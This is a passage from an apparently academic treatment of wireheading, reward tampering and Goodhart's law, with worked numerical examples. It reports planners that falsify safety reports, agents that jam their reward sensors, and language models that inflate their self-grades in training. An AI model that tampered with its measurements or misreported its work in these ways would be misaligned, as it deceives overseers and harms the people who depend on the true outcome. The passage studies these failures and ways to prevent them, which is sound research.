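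The second agent is built to reach a goal, which it recognises by a pattern in its observations. It uses the box to produce the shortest sequence that counts as success. The third is built to predict its observations correctly, and uses the box to make them predictable. The fourth is built to learn as much as possible about its environment. Ring and Orseau argue that it won't use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the outside world from the output of its own program.

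An agent that minimises expected free energy combines the first kind with the fourth. Its preferences draw it towards the box and information gain draws it away, with the threshold at 0.924 in the care home example. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggests that the resistance of the fourth agent, Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker, may depend on the box being unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability. The knowledge-seeker looks for observations that it cannot predict, and a good enough random number generator would supply them without end. An agent that minimises expected free energy is less vulnerable to this, because variation that it recognises as noise does not count as information gain. The raffle still counts because it is a real fact about the world, even though nobody cares about it.

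Ring and Orseau present most of this as "statements" and "arguments", and don't claim to have full proofs. The argument about reward is the most convincing of the four because it requires only a signal with a maximum and a way to produce that maximum without sacrificing anything.

### Moving the preference to the state

The obvious remedy is to define the planner's preference over the state of the home instead of the reports, so that falsifying the reports no longer improves the planner's score in itself. If P̃(safe) = 0.9, the forecast diverges from the preference by 0.044 under repair and 1.033 under silence, so a planner that minimises this divergence repairs the floors. So does one that maximises expected log-preference, which is −0.545 for repair and −1.643 for silence.

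Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed this remedy for agents that must learn how their environment works. The agent infers a model of the environment from its observations and actions, then computes utility from the states in the model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges that they are reasonably happy. He is evaluating his mental picture of the dogs, and he would avoid anything that made the picture less accurate.

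The difficulty is that the designer has to say what matters before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions or images of people, which it then matches to structures in whatever model it learns. He accepts that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. He supports his claim with two worked examples but offers no proof for any broad class of agents.

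The original failure returns if the planner's model is wrong. Suppose the care home's planner learned from the records of ordinary homes, where nine out of ten homes with few reports were safe, and applies the same inference to a home whose reports it has silenced. It then forecasts that the home will be safe with probability 0.9 if it silences the reports. This matches its preferred probability, so the divergence is 0, compared with 0.044 for repair. The maximiser also chooses silence, which scores −0.325, compared with −0.545 for repair. The real probability that the silenced home is safe is still 0.3.

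The proxy is now part of the planner's model. The planner maximises its own *belief* that the home is safe, which tracks safety only as long as nobody interferes with the reports. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a web page on Hibbard's proposal, describes someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. The page treats such errors as much simpler failures than wireheading, but in the care home the modelling error causes the wireheading.

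Still, the planner that prefers safety falsifies reports by mistake, so it will go back to repairing floors if somebody shows it that people fell in a few silenced homes. The same evidence would make no difference to the planner that prefers few reports, which falsifies them knowingly. The planner that prefers safety also has a reason to look for that evidence, since it is making a bad decision by its own standards. This is a considerable advantage, but it depends on the evidence arriving through a channel the planner hasn't already silenced.

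A designer can sometimes translate a preference over readings into one over states. Champion and colleagues, who used a 60% sensor to show that this can fail, also describe when it works. Each hidden state produces readings with certain probabilities, and the preference over readings must be a mixture of those distributions. If reports are accurate, every preference meets this condition, and P̃(few) = 0.9 translates into P̃(safe) = 0.9. If reports are silenced, both states always produce "few", so no preference over safety corresponds to P̃(few) = 0.9. The translation therefore depends on the condition of the sensor, which is one of the things the planner chooses.

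Including the condition of the reporting system in the hidden state doesn't solve this, because many different preferences over states then match the same preference over readings. For example, P̃(few) = 0.9 is equally consistent with wanting a safe home with working reports 90% of the time and with wanting an unsafe home with silenced reports 90% of the time.

### Learning the goal from a signal the agent can corrupt

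If designers can't write down a preference over states, an agent could try to learn one from the rewards people give it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such an agent would still tamper with its reward sensor. In their model, someone looks at the state s and issues an inner reward equal to the state's true utility. The agent sees only d(inner reward), where d is a *self-delusion function* that describes the condition of the sensor and is part of the state. An intact sensor has d(x) = x, and a sensor stuck at the maximum has d(x) = 1 for every x.

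Learning the goal doesn't help by itself. Suppose a chess-playing agent can bring about either a neutral position or a lost one, and isn't certain that losing is bad. It gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that values it at +1. Both value the neutral position at 0. Losing has an expected utility of −1/3, so the agent ought to choose the neutral position. But it could also lose on purpose and jam its reward sensor at 1. If it takes the reward at face value, a reward of 1 in a lost position is possible only under the second function. The agent therefore foresees that it will conclude that losing is good, and it values this plan at 1.

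The same thing happens in general. After receiving a reward of r, the agent keeps only the utility functions that assign r to the current state, so the expected utility is always r. An agent that learns its goal in this way makes the same choices as one that maximises reward.

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. For each state that might result from an action, the agent forecasts what reward the sensor will show and what the reward would be if it equalled true utility, given the agent's current uncertainty about the goal. The action is allowed only if the two forecasts agree. For a lost position with a jammed sensor, the first forecast gives a reward of 1 with certainty and the second gives it with probability 1/3, so the agent may not jam the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent then values every permitted action according to its *present*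 beliefs about the goal. It can't expect to gain by steering those beliefs, although it still learns from the reward it receives.

A small simulation combined five conditions of the world with four conditions of the sensor: intact, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The reward-maximising agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only from states with an intact sensor.

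A rough counterpart in the care home would be to reject any plan whose expected reports differ from accurate ones. Silence fails this test, because the planner is certain that the reports will be "few" and gives the home a 0.3 probability of being safe. But a planner convinced that silenced homes are safe would see no discrepancy, because the test compares two of the planner's beliefs, and both can be wrong.

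Everitt and Hutter's result requires the two forecasts to agree whenever the sensor is intact. They acknowledge that they had not settled how to guarantee this or whether approximate agreement would be enough. Their theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward. A sensor stuck at exactly the value the agent expected also passes the test, though the agent has no incentive to cause this. One way of setting up the agent's initial beliefs requires some states in which the designer is sure that the sensor is intact, so someone outside the agent has to confirm those readings. In the simulation, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the probabilities of ten utility functions.

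### Whether the right kind of motivation would help

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, looks to the nature of the agent for protection against reward hacking, a wider term that covers any way of maximising a reward that its designer didn't intend. He argues that a pure reinforcement learning agent has "no possible grounds" for doing anything else, because its program works like a law of nature and nothing inside the agent could make it want something different. Living things, he argues, are also driven to maximise entropy within the constraints set by their bodies and their knowledge. This makes them curious and lets them revise even deep drives, which he says generally rules out short-sighted reward hacking. He argues that a simulated agent cannot have this kind of motivation, even if its objective contains an entropy term, because a digital computer has to suppress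 the random fluctuations of its hardware in order to work.

People complicate this argument. Kiefer discusses drugs and addictive brain stimulation as human forms of wireheading, and calls them pathological. But if living motivation is compatible with this pathology, it is at best a partial defence against wireheading. Being able to revise one's drives could also make the problem worse, since addiction changes a person's drives.

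It is also unclear why entropy would favour the right plan. In the care home, the entropy of accurate reports does favour repair, but a slightly sharper preference cancels this effect. Kiefer would reply that a term in a formula differs from physical fluctuations that drive behaviour. But those fluctuations have nothing to do with whether residents fall, and he gives no mechanism connecting the two. Everitt and Hutter's restricted agent avoids tampering on an ordinary computer, though only in a world of 20 states. Kiefer concedes that on his account plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, and that agreement on concrete values requires more.

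In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), Kiefer notes that a separate preference distribution isn't fundamental to active inference. In one formulation, the agent prefers whatever is probable under its own predictive model, averaged over actions. This seems to make the planner more vulnerable to tampering. If the care home's model kept learning, years of silenced reports would make "few" the normal reading, and the planner would prefer it for that reason.

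A different proposal, from online discussion of active inference, is that uncertainty about one's own preferences protects against tampering. For example, a student who wants to feel successful might avoid applying to a prestigious university, because a rejection would hurt, and apply to one that is sure to accept her. But she also wants a friend to think well of her, and would feel guilty about choosing the easier option. If she acts sometimes on one preference and sometimes on the other, she may apply to the prestigious university after all. This would bring her closer to real success, even though neither preference is for real success itself.

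We can test this idea on the care home example. Suppose the planner also prefers few hospital admissions, with the same preference probability of 0.9, and that admissions reflect safety accurately because the hospital counts them. A planner that follows each preference half the time silences the reports half the time, and the home is safe with probability 0.55, up from 0.30 when the reports are always silenced. A planner that has no uncertainty about its preferences and adds the two log-preferences gets −1.09 for repair and −1.75 for silence, so it always repairs the floors and the home is safe with probability 0.80. The benefit came from a second reading that the planner couldn't falsify, and switching between preferences lost part of it. If the planner could also silence the hospital, neither approach would help.

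A simpler explanation of the student's behaviour is that people care whether their sense of success is accurate, which is a preference about states.

### Language models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models*, tested what happens when a trained model controls its own reading. This matters in practice because developers increasingly use a model's evaluations of its own output in training.

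They begin with a short proof. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, one action always produces a reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, and honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1. Manipulating at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Working honestly for one step and then doing whatever is best is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating is therefore better by at least 1 − r, however much the agent values later rewards. As with the delusion box, this conclusion depends on manipulation being always available, always effective and carrying no penalty.

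For the experiment, they trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to say whether a film review was positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise a news article in one sentence. An outside measure scored every answer; for the summaries it was ROUGE, which counts the overlap with a reference summary. Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

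- **Control:** the reward was the outside score.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the outside score.
- **Selfgrade:** the reward was the model's own grade.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them reflects whether the grade determined the reward, not grading itself.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of it. On film reviews, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. In the Honest condition it was near zero or negative on film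 reviews and arithmetic, which both have clear right answers. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic in the Selfgrade condition but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn to inflate its grades without losing the ability to do the task.

The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade is the strongest part of the design. The 0.55 is harder to interpret as overconfidence, because good summaries often have low ROUGE scores, and a model asked for a grade between 0 and 1 has no particular reason to predict its ROUGE score. Tampering was also very easy, because the experimenters used the grade a model wrote down as its reward, so the models didn't have to discover a weakness in their sensor. Africa and Ting acknowledge this, along with the small number of models and tasks, and say that larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly.

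Separating the grade from the reward removed the extra inflation in these models. Africa and Ting doubt that this would always be enough, because a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it. Separation also protects only the measurement. In the Control condition, the models could no longer choose their reading, but they were still learning to maximise ROUGE, which is a proxy for summary quality.

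## Why maximising a proxy can lower the true goal

A plan chosen by maximising a proxy can be less good than its score suggested but still better than a plan picked at random. It can also leave the planner worse off than if it had searched less or done nothing. Random error in the proxy usually causes only the overestimate. Harm is much more likely when the proxy omits something valuable, because the planner can give up the omitted thing to get more of what the proxy counts.

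### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. To see how each one affects a plan, suppose an education authority wants children to read well and must decide how to spend its budget.

Selection alone can produce a regressional effect. The authority tries fifty reading schemes and adopts the one with the highest test scores. A test score is reading ability plus noise, so the winning scheme is probably both good and lucky, and its scores will be lower next year. *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of height in basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who is 6'3". Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect "cannot be avoided", since any inexact measure diverges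 from the goal among the highest scores.

An extremal effect occurs when the search reaches a region where the old relationship doesn't hold. In the authority's records, children who practise 10 to 40 minutes a day read better the longer they practise, so it schedules five hours of practice a day. The relationship may be the same everywhere but more complicated than the planner assumed, as with the proxy U = m, which fitted the data only because m had always been small. Or the process itself may change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. More data from the familiar range might expose an oversimplified formula, but it can't reveal a change that happens only outside that range.

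Causal failures of a proxy occur only when the planner intervenes. Suppose children from homes with many books read well, mainly because parents who buy books also read to their children. If the authority posts a hundred books to every home, the number of books rises but reading hardly improves. The proxy would still work for selection, because homes that already had many books tend to have good readers. Causal failures can happen even when the planner has full knowledge. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind.

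In the adversarial case, somebody else responds to the proxy. A publisher learns that the authority buys schemes by test score, and puts practice questions for that test into its most profitable schemes. Profit may be unrelated to test scores across all the schemes on the market, but the profitable schemes are now overrepresented among the high-scoring ones, which are the only ones the authority looks at, so the authority's own selection helps the publisher sell them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from the cobra effect, in which the planner creates the problem by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story, which they treat as doubtful, that the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

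*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes four ways the average true value V of the remaining options can behave as the minimum acceptable proxy value U rises. With no Goodhart effect, U still helps rank the remaining options, and the average V approaches its maximum. In the benign case, U stops being informative, but the average V still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, the average V stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the strong case it falls. Only the strong case does harm, though a weak effect can waste a lot of effort.

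Regressional effects are benign if the errors are normally distributed and independent of V. Extremal effects can be strong. For example, if V = m − 0.01m², true utility falls once m passes 50. Delivering books barely changes reading, so it wastes the money, but it does harm only if the money would otherwise have paid for something better, such as teachers. Adversarial effects can be strong because someone deliberately adds error where the planner will select it. If the story of the cobra breeders is true, they left India with more cobras than before the reward.

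### The best of a thousand options

As an example of the regressional case, suppose a planner has 1,000 options, and that the true value V and the error X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Their sum U has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.414. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average, so the highest U is on average about 3.24 × 1.414 = 4.58. Since V and X have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given U, so the chosen option has an expected V of 2.29 and an expected error of 2.29.

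The planner's choice scores 4.58 on the proxy, but its expected true value is half that, 2.29. This is still much better than a random choice, which would average 0, and the probability that the chosen option's true value is below 0 is only 1 in 1,001. A planner that could observe V directly would have got 3.24, so the noise reduces the expected true value by 0.95.

| Options searched | Expected U of the winner | Expected V of the winner |
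|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

More searching increases the disappointment and the true utility by the same amount. In general, the expected V of an option with score U is

E(V | U) = U × var(V) / [var(V) + var(X)]

If the errors were three times as spread out as the true utilities, V would account for only a tenth of the score. The best of 1,000 options would have an expected U of 10.25 and an expected V of 1.03, so the search would still raise V, though not by much.

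Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value. They showed that the winning estimate will be too high on average even if every estimate is unbiased before selection. If three projects are all worth exactly 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the planner should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment is smaller if the projects differ in value. With true values one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, even though the planner picks the best project 73% of the time. The 2006 paper gave this figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) revised after a reader noticed an error in the simulation.

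*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and not a bad decision. In the 1,000-option example, picking the highest U is still the best the planner can do. But the post also describes decision trees, in which a planner values a plan by looking ahead to its own later choices. Here over-optimism can affect the decision itself, because the planner may value a later choice that only gives it a chance to make a mistake. Suppose one plan yields 0.5 for certain. Another leads to a later choice between two options that are both worth 0, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The higher of those two estimates averages 0.56. A planner that takes it at face value will choose the second plan 52% of the time and lose 0.5 whenever it does.

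Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism", which means starting with a view of how much the options are likely to vary in true value, then using Bayes' theorem to pull each estimate towards the average. For the 1,000 options, this halves every score. The ranking stays the same, but the disappointment disappears because the planner now expects the 2.29 it gets. If some estimates are more reliable than others, the ranking can change too. An option with a score of 3 and an error variance of 1 has an adjusted value of 1.5, so it is a worse choice than an option with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25, which has an adjusted value of 1.6.

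Manheim and Garrabrant are right that no planner can avoid selecting for error, but a planner that accounts for the typical size of its errors can at least avoid being surprised by them. It must also account for how the errors are distributed, since *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that further maximisation can be harmful when the errors have heavier tails than the goal.

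### Features the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a planner whose proxy contains no random error but is incomplete. Their subject is an AI system working for a person, though the model fits any planner. A state of the world is a list of features, such as how much happiness and how much beauty there is. The model makes four assumptions:

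- True utility V increases with every feature.
- The proxy U increases with some of the features and ignores the rest, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call unmentioned.
- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if its cost c(s) is at most 0, and having more of any feature costs more.
- Every feature has a lower bound.

Their first theorem is that if the planner keeps improving the proxy U until it settles at a maximum, every feature that U omits ends up at its lower bound. To see why, suppose one of these features were still above its lower bound. The planner could reduce it slightly without affecting U and spend the freed resources on a feature that U includes. This would raise U, so U was not at its maximum.

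Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. As it raises the proxy, it may pass through the best possible state, which has 5 of everything and a total of 20. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues until it has 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. In their simulations, true utility ended below its starting value whichever pair of features the proxy contained.

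Maximising a proxy lowers the true goal in this way only if features compete for resources. If reading and music lessons share the school day, an authority that maximises reading scores will cut music. It won't cut down the trees in the playground, because that frees no time for reading. It also won't cut anything that helps children to read, such as a good breakfast. A proxy can therefore safely omit a feature unless the planner can raise the score by reducing it.

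Neth gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone, because happiness is easier to measure. Neither feature can fall below 0, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of either feature uses twice as much of the resource as the last. The best feasible state divides the resources equally, with x = y = log₂10 ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of 6.64. Maximising the proxy drives beauty to 0, which leaves 2^x = 19, so x and true utility are both ≈ 4.25.

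This lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the starting point is (2, 2).

The route matters as well, if we suppose that the planner doesn't touch beauty until it has used up its spare resources.

| Stage | Starting from (3, 3) | Starting from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 6.58 | 6.00 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 4.25 |

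Starting from (2, 2), the planner reaches a true utility of 6 and then loses nearly all of the gain. Starting from (3, 3), its true utility returns to 6 at x = 4 and y = 2. By then it has made 80% of the possible improvement in the proxy, and gaining the last quarter-unit of happiness reduces beauty by two units.

### When an omission does harm

Driving beauty to 0 sounds bad, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is. If beauty mattered very little, neglecting it might be the right decision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem therefore adds a condition on true utility and cost, which Neth calls Compactness:

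*For every number r, the set of states with V(s) ≥ r and c(s) ≤ 0 is compact.*

A compact set is closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads out of it. Here this means that any sufficiently large change either uses too many resources or makes things worse than r. The definition does not involve the lower bounds on features. By the theorem, Compactness holds if and only if maximising any incomplete proxy eventually makes true utility arbitrarily low, provided that a feature the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10, the planner would finish with x = 4.32 and a true utility of −5.68.

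Diminishing returns are the usual reason for Compactness to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the extra true utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra cost. Under some further technical conditions, Compactness follows if the sensitivity of each feature shrinks towards zero as the feature increases. (Their recommender example only partly fits the theorem. Squares start to rise again below zero, so pushing diversity into negative numbers would use up resources, and the loss stops at a total of 14.1.)

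One of Neth's two objections is that Compactness is too weak to show that anything bad will happen. His example satisfies Compactness, but a planner that starts from (2, 2) ends up better off because beauty can't fall below 0. The theorem shows how bad things would get if the lower bounds were low, but they might not be.

His other objection is that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If V is never less than some number r, then every feasible state has V of at least r, and the set of these states is unbounded, which violates Compactness. But proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth applies a squashing function to x + y, which keeps true utility between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The planner makes the same mistake as before, even though Compactness no longer holds. Neth adds that unbounded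 utilities cause problems in decisions under uncertainty, so a condition that requires them is a poor starting assumption.

He proposes two replacements. The weaker one is Minimal Balance:

*In every feasible state that maximises true utility, some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound.*

Combined with the first theorem, this proves that a state that maximises the proxy never maximises true utility. It doesn't prove that the planner would have done better to leave things alone. For that, Neth needs Actual Balance:

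*Some unmentioned feature k is above its lower bound in the starting state, and the starting state has higher true utility than every feasible state in which k is at its lower bound.*

Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, and it also implies that maximising the proxy eventually lowers true utility below its starting value. In the example with happiness and beauty, Minimal Balance holds wherever the planner starts. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because that state is worth 6 and the best state without beauty is worth 4.25. It fails from (2, 2), which is worth 4.

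These conditions also assume less about value than Compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only that some states be best. Someone who doubts that beauty and happiness can be added up on a numerical scale can still accept either condition.

Actual Balance does, to some extent, assume what it is supposed to prove. Under this condition, losing feature k completely would be worse than the status quo, and by the first theorem the planner will lose it completely. Nobody who expected the proxy to turn out well would accept the condition. It is still useful because it replaces a vague worry with a question that people can often answer: does the proxy omit anything so important that no gain elsewhere would make up for losing all of it? For a school judged only on reading scores, the children's safety is an obvious answer.

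All of these results concern where the planner ends up in the long run. They don't establish how soon true utility starts to fall, or whether it rises first. Neth accepts this, but replies that it would be foolish to hope we will all be dead before proxies fail. The theorems also don't apply to a planner that stops well short of the maximum, as it may if it runs out of time or lacks the power to go further.

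The basic model also has no uncertainty. Neth suggests reading each number as the *expected* amount of a feature under a plan, which extends the results to expected-utility planners if true utility depends only on those expected amounts. The extension doesn't cover anyone who cares how features vary together, such as someone who wants beauty most when happiness is low.

Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state reached by maximising the proxy. In this example it is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.40, calculated before rounding. If the planner could measure true utility and maximise it directly, doing so would be worthwhile if the measurement reduced utility by less than 2.40. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting point minus that of the state reached by maximising the proxy. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), so maximising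 the proxy from (2, 2) is still better than doing nothing.

### Changing the proxy

A planner that obeys the axioms of decision theory still needs a proxy, because the axioms don't specify its goal. Learning people's preferences first, an option Neth considers, is no easier than constructing a good proxy. The representation theorems imply that, under suitable assumptions, learning someone's preferences is the same task as learning their utility function.

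The simplest of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's more practical suggestions is to forbid the planner from changing any feature that the proxy leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, provided that the proxy correctly values the features it includes. In the happiness and beauty example, a planner that had to keep beauty at 3 would stop at a true utility of 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. One that had to keep it at 2 would stop at 6. They admit that it is hard to build a planner that leaves a large set of unlisted features unchanged.

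They also consider letting a person watch the planner and either replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the planner off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the planner might destroy a huge amount of some unmentioned feature for a tiny gain in the proxy before anybody could react. The only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient planner, which reduces unmentioned features only when this is necessary to improve the proxy. If the proxy consists of the features with the highest sensitivity, an efficient planner that raises the proxy will also raise true utility, at least near the starting point. The person must then update the proxy before the planner goes too far, so this works only if the planner changes the world slowly enough for people to respond in time.

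At (4, 2) in Neth's example, one more unit of resources spent on beauty would add four times as much true utility as the same unit spent on happiness. Someone who noticed this could change the proxy from happiness to beauty, and the planner would move back towards the balanced state. With more than two features, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a planner reaches the best feasible state if the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive features and everything else stays fixed. The planner then keeps moving resources from where they add the least true utility to where they add the most.

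Neth replies that this requires nearly everything whose absence led people to use a proxy. Any feature may become the most or least sensitive one, so all of them must be measurable, and working out their sensitivities means measuring true utility. Holding the other features fixed is difficult if nobody can observe them. The proof also relies on Compactness. Neth considers using several proxies at once and requiring good results on all of them, as some machine learning researchers do, but points out that a feature nobody can measure will be missing from every proxy.

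These objections rule out the guarantee of reaching the best state, but updating a proxy can still be useful, and Neth agrees that it can sometimes prevent failure. He also defends people accused of moving the goalposts when an AI system passes a test of intelligence. If the test was only a proxy for intelligence, replacing it is reasonable once a system can pass without being generally intelligent.

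### Stopping early

Neth's last remedy, chill optimisation, needs much less information, because the planner only has to know whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much. The planner optimises the best proxy available and stops if true utility is falling. It then tries to construct a better proxy and starts again. This may not find the best state, and true utility might fall from the first step, in which case the planner stops slightly worse off than when it began.

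It can be hard to tell even whether the true goal is improving or getting worse. An authority that cuts music lessons may not see the consequences for years, when it is too late to stop. If things do get worse, the cause may be a recession or somebody else's sabotage, and the planner might abandon a policy that was helping. Institutions can also have legal reasons to carry on with a failing target. For AI, the remedy assumes that the system will let people switch it off. Neth thinks this is uncertain, but argues that ensuring it is probably easier than constructing the ideal proxy for every situation.

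It is also possible to choose the stopping point from the proxy alone, if one knows roughly how wrong the proxy is. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule for doing this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups their paper with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's as work on limiting how hard a system optimises. (Another such method is the quantiliser, which picks at random from the highest-scoring actions instead of taking the very best.)

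Karwowski and colleagues describe each plan by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A plan's expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The available plans form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction through it. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree, and at 0° they rank all plans identically.

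A planner that starts inside the solid and improves the proxy as fast as possible moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between this direction and the true reward's is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the planner reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows as the planner approaches the proxy's maximum.

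They checked how often this happens in small artificial environments, including grids and branching trees. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, called one the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to create proxies of varying quality. In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below its peak. This percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how often carefully designed proxies fail. But the experiments show that the true reward can rise and then fall even when nobody has chosen a proxy that is especially easy to exploit.

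The stopping rule uses α, the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. Before each step, the planner calculates how much the proxy would gain per unit of distance moved. It stops before the first step for which this rate is less than sin α times the rate for moving straight in the proxy's direction.

A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction increases the proxy at cos φ times the maximum rate. The true reward's direction could differ from the proxy's by up to α, so it could be at an angle of up to φ + α to the step. If φ + α exceeds 90°, which happens exactly when cos φ < sin α, the step might lower the true reward.

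The same geometry applies to Neth's example, in which the proxy points along the happiness axis and true utility points halfway between happiness and beauty. The angle between them is 45°, so the planner should stop once happiness rises at less than 0.71 of the full rate. From (3, 3), it raises happiness at the full rate until it runs out of spare resources. The next step would follow the resource limit, lowering beauty and raising happiness at only 0.55 of the full rate, so the planner stops at a true utility of 6.58. If it wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20°, it would continue until happiness rose at less than 0.34 of the full rate. By then happiness would be 3.87 and beauty 2.42, and true utility would have fallen to 6.29.

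When Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule in their environments, the true reward never fell below its earlier peak. They had constructed both reward functions, so they could calculate the angle. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule is very cautious because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the angle might fall, even when most of the candidates would have kept rising. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

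To use the rule, a planner must estimate how often its plans visit each state. It can do this from trial runs, though a large environment may take many runs and the estimates may be noisy. It also needs an upper limit on the angle. If this limit is too high, the planner only stops sooner than necessary, but if it is too low, the harm can, in the worst case, be as great as if the planner had not stopped at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by having experts judge the true reward in some cases, or from the amount of data used to train the proxy. Somebody therefore still has to compare the proxy with the true goal, but can do so in advance rather than having to notice a decline as it happens.

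## How accurate a proxy must be to be safe to maximise

A planner that fully maximises a proxy needs the proxy to be accurate wherever the search might lead. If the proxy U is within α of the true utility V on every outcome, the plan that maximises expected U has an expected V at most 2α below that of the best plan, because U can overrate the chosen plan by at most α and underrate the best plan by at most α. Accuracy on average, or on a large sample of outcomes, gives no such guarantee. Researchers have proved several theorems about partly accurate proxies that are easy to mistake for stronger results.

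### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets the strictest standard. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of plans in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. If U and V are unhackable, no change of plan can raise expected U while lowering expected V. Ties are allowed, so U may rank two plans equally even when V does not.

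Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Ignoring differences in value can also be harmless. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 rather than 2, the same proxy is hackable, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

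These safe simplifications depend on each plan fixing in advance which rooms the robot cleans. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin, cleaning just the attic on heads and nothing on tails. This plan averages 0.5 on both the two-room proxy and the true utility, while cleaning just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true utility. Switching from the kitchen plan to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy but lowers the true utility, so the two-room proxy is hackable.

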